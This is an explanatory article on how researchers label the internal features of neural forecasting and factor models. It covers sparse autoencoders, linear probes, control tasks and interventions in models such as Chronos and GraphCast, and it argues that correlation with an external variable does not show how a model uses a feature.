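# Correlation and causal tests in interpreting the learned features of forecasting models

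## What is inside a forecasting model, and what can be claimed about it

A neural forecasting model is a computer program that uses past data to predict the future. It might use a year of prices to predict next month's inflation, or this morning's air pressure to predict tomorrow's wind. The model learns to do this through training, which adjusts millions of numerical weights until the forecasts are good, rather than by following rules its designers wrote. Training leaves no record of what any one weight is for, so interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. One of their most common methods is to find a quantity inside the model that rises and falls with a familiar quantity outside it, such as inflation or the strength of a storm, and name it after that familiar quantity. The name may well be right, but it can mean several different things, some much harder to show than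 others. Following a few numbers through a real model helps explain why.

### From past values to a forecast

*Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network designed for language can forecast a numerical series with almost no redesign, provided the numbers first become tokens, the discrete symbols on which language models operate. The system divides each value by the average absolute size of the series. If inflation over four months is 2, 3, 3 and 4 percent, that average is 3 and the series becomes 0.67, 1, 1 and 1.33. The system then rounds each result to the nearest of 4,094 evenly spaced points between −15 and 15 and keeps only the point's number, which gives 2138, 2184, 2184 and 2229. By the formula in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), neighbouring points lie 30s/(B − 1) apart in the original units, where s is the average size and B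 the number of points. For this series the gap is about 0.02 of a percentage point, so rounding loses little precision.

The four integers then enter a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which is a stack of layers. Each integer becomes a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the largest 2024 version), and every layer adds an adjustment to each list, computed partly from the other months' lists. After 24 layers, a second stack of 24 converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. Chronos draws one token according to those probabilities. A draw of 2206, for instance, converts back to 1.16 and then, multiplied by 3, to 3.49 percent. Chronos appends the draw to the series and moves on to the next month. Repeating the whole run gives a distribution of possible futures. Ansari and colleagues used 20 runs in their tests.

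Interpretability research works from the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, that some part of the model produces for a given input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the computation as a chain in which a₀ is the input, each layer's activation is aₙ = fₙ(aₙ₋₁), and the last activation is the output. Anyone with access to the model can record these intermediate values. They can also run experiments by overwriting one of the values and letting the later layers compute from it.

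Chronos is a time-series foundation model, a large model pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones. Designs vary within this class. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model that uses short stretches of the series as tokens instead of single values, and alternates between layers that compare moments within one series and layers that compare related series at the same moment. It also outputs quantiles directly (the value that the outcome should fall below 10 percent of the time, 50 percent of the time and so on), so it doesn't need to draw samples. The later model still has layers of activations between input and output.

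The same holds when the input is text. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) gave *Wall Street Journal* articles to Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model from Google, and asked whether each article would raise or lower one of fourteen quantities, among them consumer prices and the three-month Treasury bill rate. The model had to answer P for an increase, N for a decrease or U for uncertain. The researchers averaged the answers over many articles to produce a forecast they could compare with surveys of professional forecasters. To study the model's internals, they used a finer measure, the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to N's, which varies smoothly even when the letter stays the same.

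The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so one miss of three points raises it more than three misses of one point. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the accuracy of a whole forecast distribution. It is the average distance between the model's draws and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws, and lower is better. If a model gives 3 and 4 percent equal chances and inflation comes in at 4, the CRPS is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The choice of score matters in experiments on a model's internals because a change there can widen the spread of a forecast without moving its centre, which would leave the RMSE of the central forecast unchanged.

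### Features and their labels

A *component* is any internal part of a model that a researcher can measure or change, such as a hidden unit (one entry in one of those lists), an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions), a whole layer, or a feature. A *feature* is a direction in the activations (a fixed weighting of the numbers in a list) that the researcher treats as a single item to interpret.

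Why directions, when single hidden units would be simpler? Chen and colleagues give the usual explanation. A list of a few thousand numbers has to carry far more concepts than it has positions, so each concept spreads over many positions and each position serves several concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation as a few active features out of a large stock, then decodes them back into an approximation of the original. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained SAEs at six points in the largest 2024 Chronos model. With a for the activation, the two steps are:

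z = TopK(E(a − c) + b)

â = Dz + c

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. The encoding step turns the 1,024 numbers in a into 8,192, keeps the 64 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each position in z is one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. The decoding step adds up the active features' directions, each scaled by its feature's strength, to produce â. The gap between a and â is the *reconstruction error*, and training minimizes its square, ‖a − â‖². Other SAEs replace the fixed limit of 64 with a training penalty that grows with the number or strength of the active features. Training either kind of SAE does not change the forecaster's own weights.

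An SAE produces numbered features, which researchers then have to name. A feature's name, or *label*, usually comes from an *external variable*, a quantity measured outside the model, such as inflation or air pressure. Mishra ran Chronos on artificial series with known properties (trends, seasonal cycles, sudden shifts in level) and computed the Pearson correlation between each feature's activation and each property, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line on a scale from −1 to 1. Mishra labeled each feature with the property it tracked best, or "unknown" if no correlation was high enough. Chen and colleagues started from 46 economic topics, generated sample phrases for each, and assigned features to the topic that activated them most strongly and selectively. This gave 7,278 of 131,072 features labels such as "Inflation" and "Monetary Policy". Both teams later intervened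 on their features, but they based the labels only on when each feature was active, which a researcher could do without looking at any forecasts.

The researcher first picks an external variable, then trains a *probe*, a small separate model, to predict it from the activations. Most probes are linear. They are kept simple partly because of a concern, reported in the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that a more complex probe may infer things that the network itself never uses.

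### Four claims about one feature

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a model that forecasts interest rates from news, and labels it "inflation". The label could stand for any of these claims, in rising order of strength:

1. The feature's activation correlates with inflation.
2. A probe can decode inflation from the feature.
3. The forecast depends on the feature.
4. The feature does a stated job, such as passing inflation news into the rate forecast.

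A claim of correlation requires the least evidence. The researcher records the feature's activation alongside inflation and compares the two, preferably over a period not used to choose the feature, because a few of the thousands of candidate features will match almost any series by chance.

For a single feature, decoding claims only slightly more than correlation. A linear probe on one number is a regression line, and the share of variance it explains in the data used to fit it is the correlation squared. Decoding also requires the line to hold on new data and beat a sensible baseline. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, probed a language model that other researchers had trained to sort Federal Reserve sentences by their stance on interest rates. Their probes predicted consumer price inflation and other indicators. For most of these, the probes did better on average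 than simple models based on past values, but the advantage was not statistically significant. The team then tested the inflation probe on sentences they had written about bird numbers. Its predictions went up when the numbers grew and down when they shrank, though somewhat less than for sentences about prices. Inflation was decodable, but whatever the probe had found was not specific to prices. In another experiment, they recovered rough map coordinates from an untrained network, because its inputs already contained a noisy version of them. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful baseline.

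Even a clean probe result does not show that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) offers a hint of this gap in economic data. A linear model on language models' activations estimated county unemployment and company assets more accurately than the language models' written answers did, so some of the information in the activations evidently did not reach the output.

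Correlation alone cannot show that a forecast depends on a feature. For example, a hidden unit could have activations of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 over the four months of inflation discussed earlier. It correlates perfectly with inflation, and multiplying its activations by ten gives inflation exactly. But if every weight leading out of the unit is zero, changing the last activation to 0.9 will not change the forecast. Only an intervention (removing the feature, swapping in its value from another input, or increasing or decreasing it) can distinguish this unit from one that affects the forecast. *TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) tests forecasters for correlation and dependence separately. One test checks whether a feature tracks measurable patterns in the series, such as slope or volatility. A feature can pass this test even if the forecast does not depend on it, so another test removes the feature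 and measures how much the forecast loss changes.

Claiming that a feature has a particular job requires several such results that fit together. Inflation news has to change the feature, and the feature has to move the rate forecast in the expected direction. Blocking the feature should weaken the effect of inflation news on that forecast but leave the effect of other news, such as employment news, roughly unchanged. A feature that responded to any article about the economy could pass a dependence test but fail this one.

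*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows how much the last two claims can differ, using an experiment on language. The small model GPT-2 had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and Munigety found features that were active for particular names. Removing such a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. With fifteen of them removed together, the model was still right on 98 percent of the prompts. The output therefore did depend on these features, but the results do not support the claim that the model needs them to supply the name.

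Joshi and colleagues place questions like these on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The bottom rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on one particular input had something inside been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. They note that verbs such as "encodes" may just be habit in the field, so this is probably better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

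### Cause in the model and cause in the economy

The word "cause" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the model or the economy. A feature causes a forecast if changing the feature changes the forecast, whereas the policy rate causes inflation if inflation changes when the central bank changes the rate. Either claim can be true when the other is false.

The correlation between interest rates and inflation can have the opposite sign from the causal effect of rates on inflation. Standard theory expects a rate increase to lower inflation, but historical data tend to show high rates together with high inflation. One reason is that central banks raise rates when inflation rises. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) treats the strength of that response as a causal quantity in its own right, running from inflation to the rate. Central banks may also act early. *An Interpretable Machine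 Learning Approach in Predicting Inflation Using Payments System Data* (Badrawani, 2025) mentions the argument that policymakers move in anticipation of inflation, and prices then still rise, but by less than they otherwise would have. Even statistical models meant to isolate the effect of policy can get the sign wrong. In a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *Anticipatory Monetary Policy and the ‘Price Puzzle’* (2017), one such model estimates that inflation rises by 0.1 percentage point a quarter after a one-point increase in the cash rate. Economists call this the price puzzle. One explanation, reviewed in *Monetary Tightening and the Price Puzzle in Asian Economies* (Kumar, 2026), is that the models misidentify which rate changes were surprises.

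A neural forecaster trained on such data may pick up the same pattern. Increasing its "policy rate" feature would then consistently raise its inflation forecast, so the researcher would have found a real cause of the forecast inside the model. But that finding would be no guide to what a central bank should do. A researcher can also test claims about the model by rerunning it on the same input with one number changed, which is impossible with the economy.

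Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence a label needs. Some think correlation is informative enough for many purposes, as long as the label is taken to claim only a correlation. Others think only an intervention shows what a feature does, so a label based on correlation is just a hypothesis. A third group thinks interventions can also mislead, and that their results count only alongside stated assumptions and controls.

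## The case for reading features by what they correlate with

Defenders of correlational labels can point to four uses for them, none of which requires the forecast to depend on the labeled feature. A label describes a feature in a word or two, which helps when there are thousands of features. It lets someone monitor a model by watching the feature. It can also let them use the feature to measure an external variable that nobody gave the model. Finally, it suggests which features to experiment on first.

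### How economists name a factor

Economists were labeling hidden quantities this way long before Chronos. They follow hundreds of series that tend to move together, so they compress them into a few *factors*, each a weighted average of all the series. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted average that accounts for the most variation across the data set, then the one that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The resulting factors have numbers but no names, like the features of an SAE.

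To name a factor, an economist ranks the original series by how much of each one the factor explains. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (2021) does this for a large set of British data, using R², the share of a series' variance that a regression explains:

mR²ᵢ(k) = R²ᵢ(factors 1 to k) − R²ᵢ(factors 1 to k − 1)

mR² is the extra variance in series i that factor k explains once the earlier factors are in the regression. Because principal components are uncorrelated, it equals the squared correlation between the series and the factor. The first factor explains 20.7 percent of the variation in the whole data set. The ten series most closely related to it all measure production or services, hence its label, "real activity". The second explains 8.4 percent and mainly tracks interest rates. Its mR² for 12-month LIBOR, a rate at which banks lent to each other, is 0.532, which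 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73 (or −0.73, since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary).

Correlation is unusually good evidence for interpreting a principal component. The component is a weighted average of the series, so a list of the series it correlates with almost fully describes it. Such a list leaves out more about a feature deep inside a neural network, which is a more complicated function of the inputs.

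The labels have also proved useful. In *Macro Factors in Bond Risk Premia*, Ludvigson and Ng found that "real" and "inflation" factors help forecast excess returns on US government bonds, beyond what forward rates and yield spreads already predict. Some labels also recur when the method changes. *Likelihood-Based Ergodicity Transformations in Time Series Analysis* (2026) compares factors from three differently transformed versions of the same data and finds a real-activity factor and a price factor in each. This makes it less likely that either label is an artifact of how the data were prepared.

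Economists differ in how much they read into a label. *Bayesian Estimation of the Eigenstructure in High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models* (2026) gives the name "interest-rate factor" to a factor made up mostly of Korean interest rates. It labels the other factor, which draws on several kinds of series, "more cautiously" as one of broad domestic conditions. *Feasible Weighted Projected Principal Component Analysis for Factor Models* (2021) applies the label "inflation" to a factor that loads heavily on nominal interest rates, such as the five-year government bond yield. An economist could defend this label because nominal rates partly reflect expected inflation, but that defense comes from theory, not from the correlation. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) goes further, describing one factor as reflecting "how changes in policy rates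 impact the term structure of interest rates". This is a causal claim that loadings can't establish, because they can show that these rates move together but not that one moves the others.

### Networks with economic labels

Some researchers choose the labels before they train the model. In *Time-varying Factor Augmented Vector Autoregression with Grouped Sparse Autoencoder*, Luo, Paige and Griffin (2025) built a vector autoregression, a set of linear equations that predict each variable from the recent values of all of them. Its variables are a US price index, the unemployment rate, the federal funds rate (the Federal Reserve's main policy rate) and five factors that summarize 165 other quarterly series. Unlike the SAEs in the previous section, their sparse autoencoder compresses many series into a few factors that are part of the forecaster itself.

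An ordinary autoencoder leaves its factors without a fixed meaning. If someone mixes the factors together and adjusts the decoder to undo the mixing, the reconstruction is exactly the same. Luo and colleagues limit this freedom by sorting the series into economic groups and reconstructing each series i as

x̂ᵢ = gᵢ(f ⊙ β_c)

Here f lists the five factors, c is the group that series i belongs to, and β_c lists the five weights that the whole group shares. The symbol ⊙ means that each factor is multiplied by its own weight, so a weight of zero removes that factor for the group. The team picked five anchor groups (national accounts, the labor market, prices, interest rates, and money and credit) and let only one factor reconstruct each. They prove that two versions of the model with identical reconstructions can then differ only by transforming each factor separately, without mixing factors.

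They named the factors after their anchor groups and checked the names by listing the 15 series that correlated most strongly with each factor. The price factor correlated above 0.75 with all its price series, whereas its PCA counterpart had only one correlation above 0.7. The interest-rate factor tracked short and long rates, while the nearest PCA factor tracked a mixture of labor and price series. The comparison also shows how much the factors depend on the method. The two methods shared 11 of the top 15 series for the second factor, but none for the fourth or fifth.

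In Luo and colleagues' forecast tests, their full model, which lets the coefficients of the autoregression change over time, had the lowest average error in 8 of 12 comparisons. Most of that gain came from the changing coefficients. For inflation one quarter ahead, they cut the error by 18 percent even with ordinary PCA factors, and switching to the new factors brought the reduction to about 21 percent. These comparisons rank whole models and don't test whether the unemployment forecast depends on the labor-market factor. The team can claim to know which factors reconstruct which groups, because the weights in β show that directly.

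In *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing*, Chen, Pelger and Zhu (2020) waited until after training to label their network's features. The network chooses portfolio weights for US stocks in a way that helps explain why some stocks earn higher average returns than others. It first passes 178 macroeconomic series through a long short-term memory network, which carries information forward from month to month and condenses the series into four hidden states. The researchers plotted these states over time and shaded the official US recessions. The third and fourth states in particular peaked during recessions, and they concluded that the states are "closely linked to business cycles and overall economic activity".

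That description seems fair, but it depends on a plot of one fit, which Chen, Pelger and Zhu chose as representative of the nine they trained. They warn that averaging the states across fits would be meaningless, because the first state in one fit need not correspond to the first in another. A label such as "recession state" therefore applies only to one trained network. They go a little beyond their evidence when they take the different timing of the peaks as a sign that the states capture different macroeconomic risks. They measured how strongly the portfolio weights respond to each of the 178 input series, but that does not show what each hidden state contributes.

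Kim, Jeong and Jang (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, trained each hidden unit to match its label. Their network turns data on companies and the economy into nine numbers. Each stands for a measure of what stock analysts collectively expect, such as forecast earnings per share or the disagreement among forecasts. Only these nine numbers reach the final step, a linear regression that predicts a stock's return over the following year. Training minimizes

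L = L_R + λ · (sum of the nine label errors)

where L_R is the error in predicting returns and λ sets how much the labels count. With λ at zero, the units are free to represent anything, and the model explained 7.63 percent of the variation in returns on new data. At λ = 0.3 this rose to 10.46 percent, and at λ = 1 it was still 9.37 percent. Meanwhile, the average R² for the labels rose from 7.33 percent at λ = 0.1 to 24.21 percent at λ = 1. So pushing the units toward familiar quantities made the forecasts better, at least up to a point. The design also answers part of the usual objection to correlational labels, because the forecast has to pass through the labeled units and anyone can read their weights in the regression.

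The labels fit some units much better than others. At λ = 1, the unit for earnings per share explained 71.43 percent of the variation in the real measure. The unit for changes in analysts' recommendations had a negative R² throughout, so a constant guess of zero would have been more accurate. That unit has its label only because the designers assigned it. A version trained on the labels alone reached an R² of 30.30 percent, compared with the 24.21 percent above, which suggests that training on returns makes the units match their labels less closely. The units may then carry information about returns that has little to do with analysts. Kim and colleagues call the analysts' consensus a "sufficient statistic" for the market's information, meaning a summary that loses nothing relevant, but this is better read as an assumption of the design than as a result.

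### Known quantities in pretrained forecasters

Economic series rarely come with a known true cause, so it is hard to say exactly what a label should match. Artificial series avoid this problem. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, generated seven kinds of series from formulas and tried to recover the numbers they had put into the formulas. For a steady trend, xₜ = βt + noise, the target was the slope β. For series in which each value depended on the one before, xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + noise, the target was φ. The other kinds were random walks, sudden shifts in level, sudden shifts in variance, sums of sine waves, and sine waves stretched unevenly in time.

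They fed the series to Chronos and to MOMENT, another time-series foundation model, without changing either model's weights. At each layer they pooled the activations for a series into a single list z and fitted a linear probe,

θ̂ = Wz + b

where θ̂ is the probe's estimate of the number they had used. They fitted the probes on 80 percent of the series and measured the squared error on the rest. The probes did well on trend slopes, level shifts and the coefficient φ. They did worst on the frequencies in the two kinds of sine-wave series. Most of what they could recover was available by the second layer, although estimates for variance shifts kept improving in deeper layers. Chronos gave lower errors than MOMENT for all seven kinds of series.

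This is good evidence that a simple formula can recover certain properties of a series from the activations. It is weaker evidence of what the models learned, because it compares two trained models with each other and not with an untrained baseline. Critics also argue that probing in general can make a model seem to have learned more than it has.

Real series usually combine several patterns. Pandey and colleagues made mixtures by splicing a stretch of one series into another and by adding two series together. They report that probes trained on the pure series did worse on the mixtures, and they attribute this to interference between concepts. But they found that in most layers of Chronos, adding the activations for two pure series gave nearly the same direction as the activations for their mixture, with cosine similarities close to 1. The main exception was sine waves combined with a level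 shift.

These two findings can both be true. Suppose the pure series have activations z₁ and z₂ and the mixture has exactly z₁ + z₂. A probe for the first property then gives

W(z₁ + z₂) + b = (Wz₁ + b) + Wz₂

The part in brackets is the correct estimate, and Wz₂ is an error that the second pattern adds. The error disappears only if the probe ignores z₂ entirely. A label that works on clean examples can therefore fail on mixed ones, even when the model combines the patterns in the simplest possible way. Anyone using such a probe for measurement would need to test it on data like the data they plan to measure. Pandey and colleagues suggest causal probes as a next step, but they also describe the models' layers as a "hierarchy of concept learning", which recoverability alone cannot establish.

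### Seasons, sea ice and cyclones in GraphCast

Weather offers some of the best external variables for this work because detailed records show where and when events happened. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from two recent states six hours apart. Inside it, 16 layers update a list of 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe. They trained SAEs on the eighth layer. The SAE they used for cyclones had 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at any point.

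They first looked for regular cycles. For each feature, they averaged the activation over the globe and computed its power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation repeats at each period. The average spectrum had clear peaks at half a day, a day, half a year and a year. But the daily and seasonal peaks also appeared in a copy of GraphCast with random weights. The cycles come from the weather data, so finding them in a feature is not evidence that GraphCast learned anything about days or seasons. The most active features did differ between the two models, resembling weather patterns in the trained one and mostly marking particular regions in the random one.

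Two of the seasonal features tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, even though GraphCast has no ice variable in its input or output. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model must infer the ice from other variables, but add that they "demonstrate only correlation here". Their caution is sensible, because a feature that simply followed polar temperatures would also track the ice. They also found features that followed GraphCast's own grid of points and often had little to do with the weather. A developer might want to know about these features regardless of their effect on the forecast.

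For cyclones, the researchers used maps on which people had marked the storms of 2019 to 2021. They trained a separate probe on each feature to estimate the probability that a given point lay inside a cyclone, and scored it with F1, which combines two rates:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged points that are in a cyclone, and R is the share of cyclone points that the probe flags. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48, and the best single hidden unit scored 0.01. Points outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to 1, so 0.48 is far better than chance, but it still leaves many errors. If P and R were equal, about half the flagged points would lie outside any marked storm.

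MacMillan and Ouellette recognized that such a feature might respond to strong rotation in the air at certain latitudes rather than to cyclones themselves. They therefore changed it during a forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. At every six-hour step for ten days, they multiplied the feature's activation by 1 + γ and left the rest of the layer unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. They tried values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5, and higher values produced a stronger storm. At 0.5 the storm grew without limit, as no real hurricane could, but in the other runs it kept roughly its usual path and died out over land. At moderate settings, the wind and pressure around the eye also stayed in physical balance. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

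Using correlations, the researchers picked out one feature in 4,096 that was worth changing, and the forecast moved in the direction the label suggested, as defenders of the method promise. The researchers describe a "direct causal relationship" between the feature and the strength of hurricanes, but this holds only for hurricanes in GraphCast's forecasts. They leave open whether the winds were realistic because of the feature itself or because later layers corrected for the change. One success also does not show that labels are reliable in general, a question that later ablations in GraphCast address.

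Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, examined how reliable the cyclone label is, even just as a description. They followed 205 cyclones through 2018 and 2019. In their main SAE, one feature matched the storms' positions with a median F1 of 0.512, and the next best scored only 0.203. When they trained four more SAEs on the same layer with different random starting points, the best feature's score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and in one of them it was barely higher than the second best. "The cyclone feature" thus depends partly on the particular SAE. A looser pattern did recur, in which several features shared the information about a storm's position, intensity and pressure.

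The match also changed during a storm's life. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the main feature reached an F1 of 0.846 near the storm's peak, but the match was weak and inconsistent while the storm was still forming. A forecaster who used the feature as a monitor would therefore get poor readings on young storms, which are arguably the most important to detect.

Liu and colleagues also compared each layer's best feature with the storm's current position and its position six hours later. In the first seven layers the feature matched the current position at least as well as the later one, and from the eighth layer on it matched the later one better. GraphCast also predicts six hours ahead, but the researchers do not conclude that its layers gradually move the storm to its later position, or that the forecast relies on these features to do so. They write that their results "establish correspondence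 rather than use", and that finding out whether GraphCast relies on the features would take interventions.

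## Why correlation does not show what a component does

The gap between correspondence and use is easiest to see in a model small enough to write out in full. Suppose a model forecasts interest rates from two series, growth x and inflation z. Each series has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The model has two hidden units:

h₁ = x

h₂ = z

forecast = 0.8h₁ + 0h₂

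The weight on unit h₂ is zero, so changing the unit's value would not change the forecast. But a researcher who cannot see the weights, and who records both units and the forecast over many months, might well report that h₂ is an inflation unit that drives the rate forecast. Unit h₂ tracks inflation perfectly. It also correlates 0.9 with growth, and therefore with the forecast, because the forecast is growth multiplied by 0.8 and multiplying a series by a positive number doesn't change its correlations. A regression of the forecast on h₂ has a slope of 0.72 and explains 81 percent of the variance.

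The forecast depends entirely on h₁, but a researcher could mislabel it. If the researcher's list of external variables includes inflation but not growth, h₁ will be labeled an inflation unit because its correlation with inflation is 0.9. The label will seem correct as long as growth and inflation move together. If growth then falls to one standard deviation below its mean while inflation rises to one above, anyone relying on the label will expect h₁ to be high. It will actually be −1, matching growth, and the forecast will be −0.8.

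A regression of the forecast on both units together would show which one the forecast depends on, since it would return weights of 0.8 and 0. That works because there are only two units, they are not perfectly correlated, and the forecast is an exact weighted sum of them. The largest 2024 version of Chronos has 1,024 numbers at each position of each layer, and a monthly economic data set may cover only a few hundred months, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit equally well. If growth and inflation correlated perfectly, no amount of data could separate h₁ from h₂, although the forecast would still depend on only one of them.

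### Shared causes, proxies and rotated factors

Growth and inflation can correlate at 0.9 without either affecting the other. Suppose overall demand u moves both:

x = √0.9·u + √0.1·e₁

z = √0.9·u + √0.1·e₂

If u, e₁ and e₂ are independent and each have variance 1, the correlation between x and z is exactly 0.9. A new fuel tax that raises prices through e₂ alone would change h₂ but not the forecast.

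Inside a neural forecaster, a shared cause is the normal situation, because the model computes every component from the same input. A jump in the oil price can change hundreds of activations and the forecast too, whether or not the forecast depends on those particular activations. So some correlation between a feature and the forecast is only to be expected. (Slow-moving series add to the problem, because two unrelated series that both drift can correlate strongly by chance.)

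The mislabeled h₁ is an example of the proxy problem, in which a component responds to one quantity but the researcher names it after another that usually moves with it. The GraphCast sea-ice features may be another example. It helps to compare the component with more external variables and to check periods when the candidate variables did not move together. No list of candidates is complete, however, so the component may still be responding to a variable that nobody tested.

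Factors raise a further problem, because the same data can support different sets of them. The previous section mentioned that mixing an autoencoder's factors need not change its reconstruction. With two factors, a short calculation shows why. Let f₁ be a growth factor and f₂ an inflation factor, this time uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The fitted values of all the series are Λf, where f lists the two factors and Λ holds each series' weights on them. Now rotate the factors by an angle θ, using the matrix

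R = [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Rotating forward and then back changes nothing, so RᵀR is the identity matrix, and

Λf = (ΛRᵀ)(Rf)

The new factors g = Rf, with new weights ΛRᵀ, fit every series exactly as well as the old ones. They are also still uncorrelated, with variances of 1. At θ = 45 degrees they are

g₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

g₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Each new factor has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each old one. An economist could reasonably call g₂ "demand", since it rises when growth and inflation rise together, and g₁ "supply", since it rises when growth is high and inflation low. Both sets of names make sense, and both sets of factors fit the data equally well. A forecast of 0.8f₁ becomes 0.57g₁ + 0.57g₂, so the same predictions can be described as using only growth or as using demand and supply equally.

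PCA fixes the rotation by giving the first factor as much variance as possible, and Luo and colleagues fixed it by tying each factor to a group of series. Both conventions are sensible, but neither shows that the economy itself is divided into those factors. Rotation is less of a problem for claims about how the forecast depends on the factors. In either description, the forecast rises by 0.8 when f₁ rises by 1 and f₂ does not change, so a researcher can still ask how the forecast responds to a change in any stated direction.

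### When the probe does the work

A probe has its own weights, so it can do a calculation that the model never does. Suppose one unit in a layer contains the logarithm of this month's price level and another contains the logarithm of the price level a year earlier. A linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts the second from the first to get annual inflation. Inflation is then decodable even if the model never takes the difference. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough training data.

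In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probes explained 91 percent of the variation on places held back from training. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that this result could mislead. If the model has a feature for each country, a probe can weight each feature by that country's latitude, and the result will look like a map even though the probe supplied all the geometry.

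To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to the true location, which would be 0.5 for random guesses. In the largest model, the average score worsened from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from other places but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model has location features of its own, and note that features for larger regions could produce the same result.

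The same shortcut is possible with historical economic data. A model might have features that mark decades but none for inflation. A probe could still estimate inflation by weighting each decade's feature by that decade's average inflation. Holding out a whole decade for testing would expose this, but splitting the months at random would not, because every decade would appear in both the training and test data.

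Hewitt and Liang designed a more general check, the *control task*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, which come in 45 types. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. No language model has any reason to learn these random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. The measure of interest is

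selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The probe with the hidden layer could therefore have reached its score on real tags largely by memorizing, which accuracy alone would not reveal. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the linear probe was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

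*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task with random labels. Its prompting method scored 74 percent on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov instead scored probes by how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorize the labels needs a longer message, so the score reflects effort as well as accuracy.

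Random tags for words have no direct equivalent in a time series, but two recent papers on language and symbol sequences suggest adaptations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that gives every activation at the same position in a sequence the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by decoding the position. For economic data, a researcher could assign each year a random number. A probe that can learn these numbers can distinguish the years, which makes its success with inflation less impressive. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a control that swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, keeping each sequence's internal pattern intact. This would suit data on hundreds of storms or stocks, but it is harder to apply to US inflation, which has only one history.

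### Decodable but unused

Good controls can show that the information comes from the activations and not from the probe, but h₂ in the two-unit model would pass all of them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy demonstrated the problem in trained language models, in an experiment that *Probing Classifiers* reviews. They built training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so learning to distinguish its values could not help a model. Probes could still predict the property from the model's activations.

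In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses a property. They trained a linear probe to predict the property from the model's activations, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. They did this at the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, and then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations.

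Probes correctly classified whether a word began a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the same answer. Removing that information from BERT barely changed its accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 percent. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

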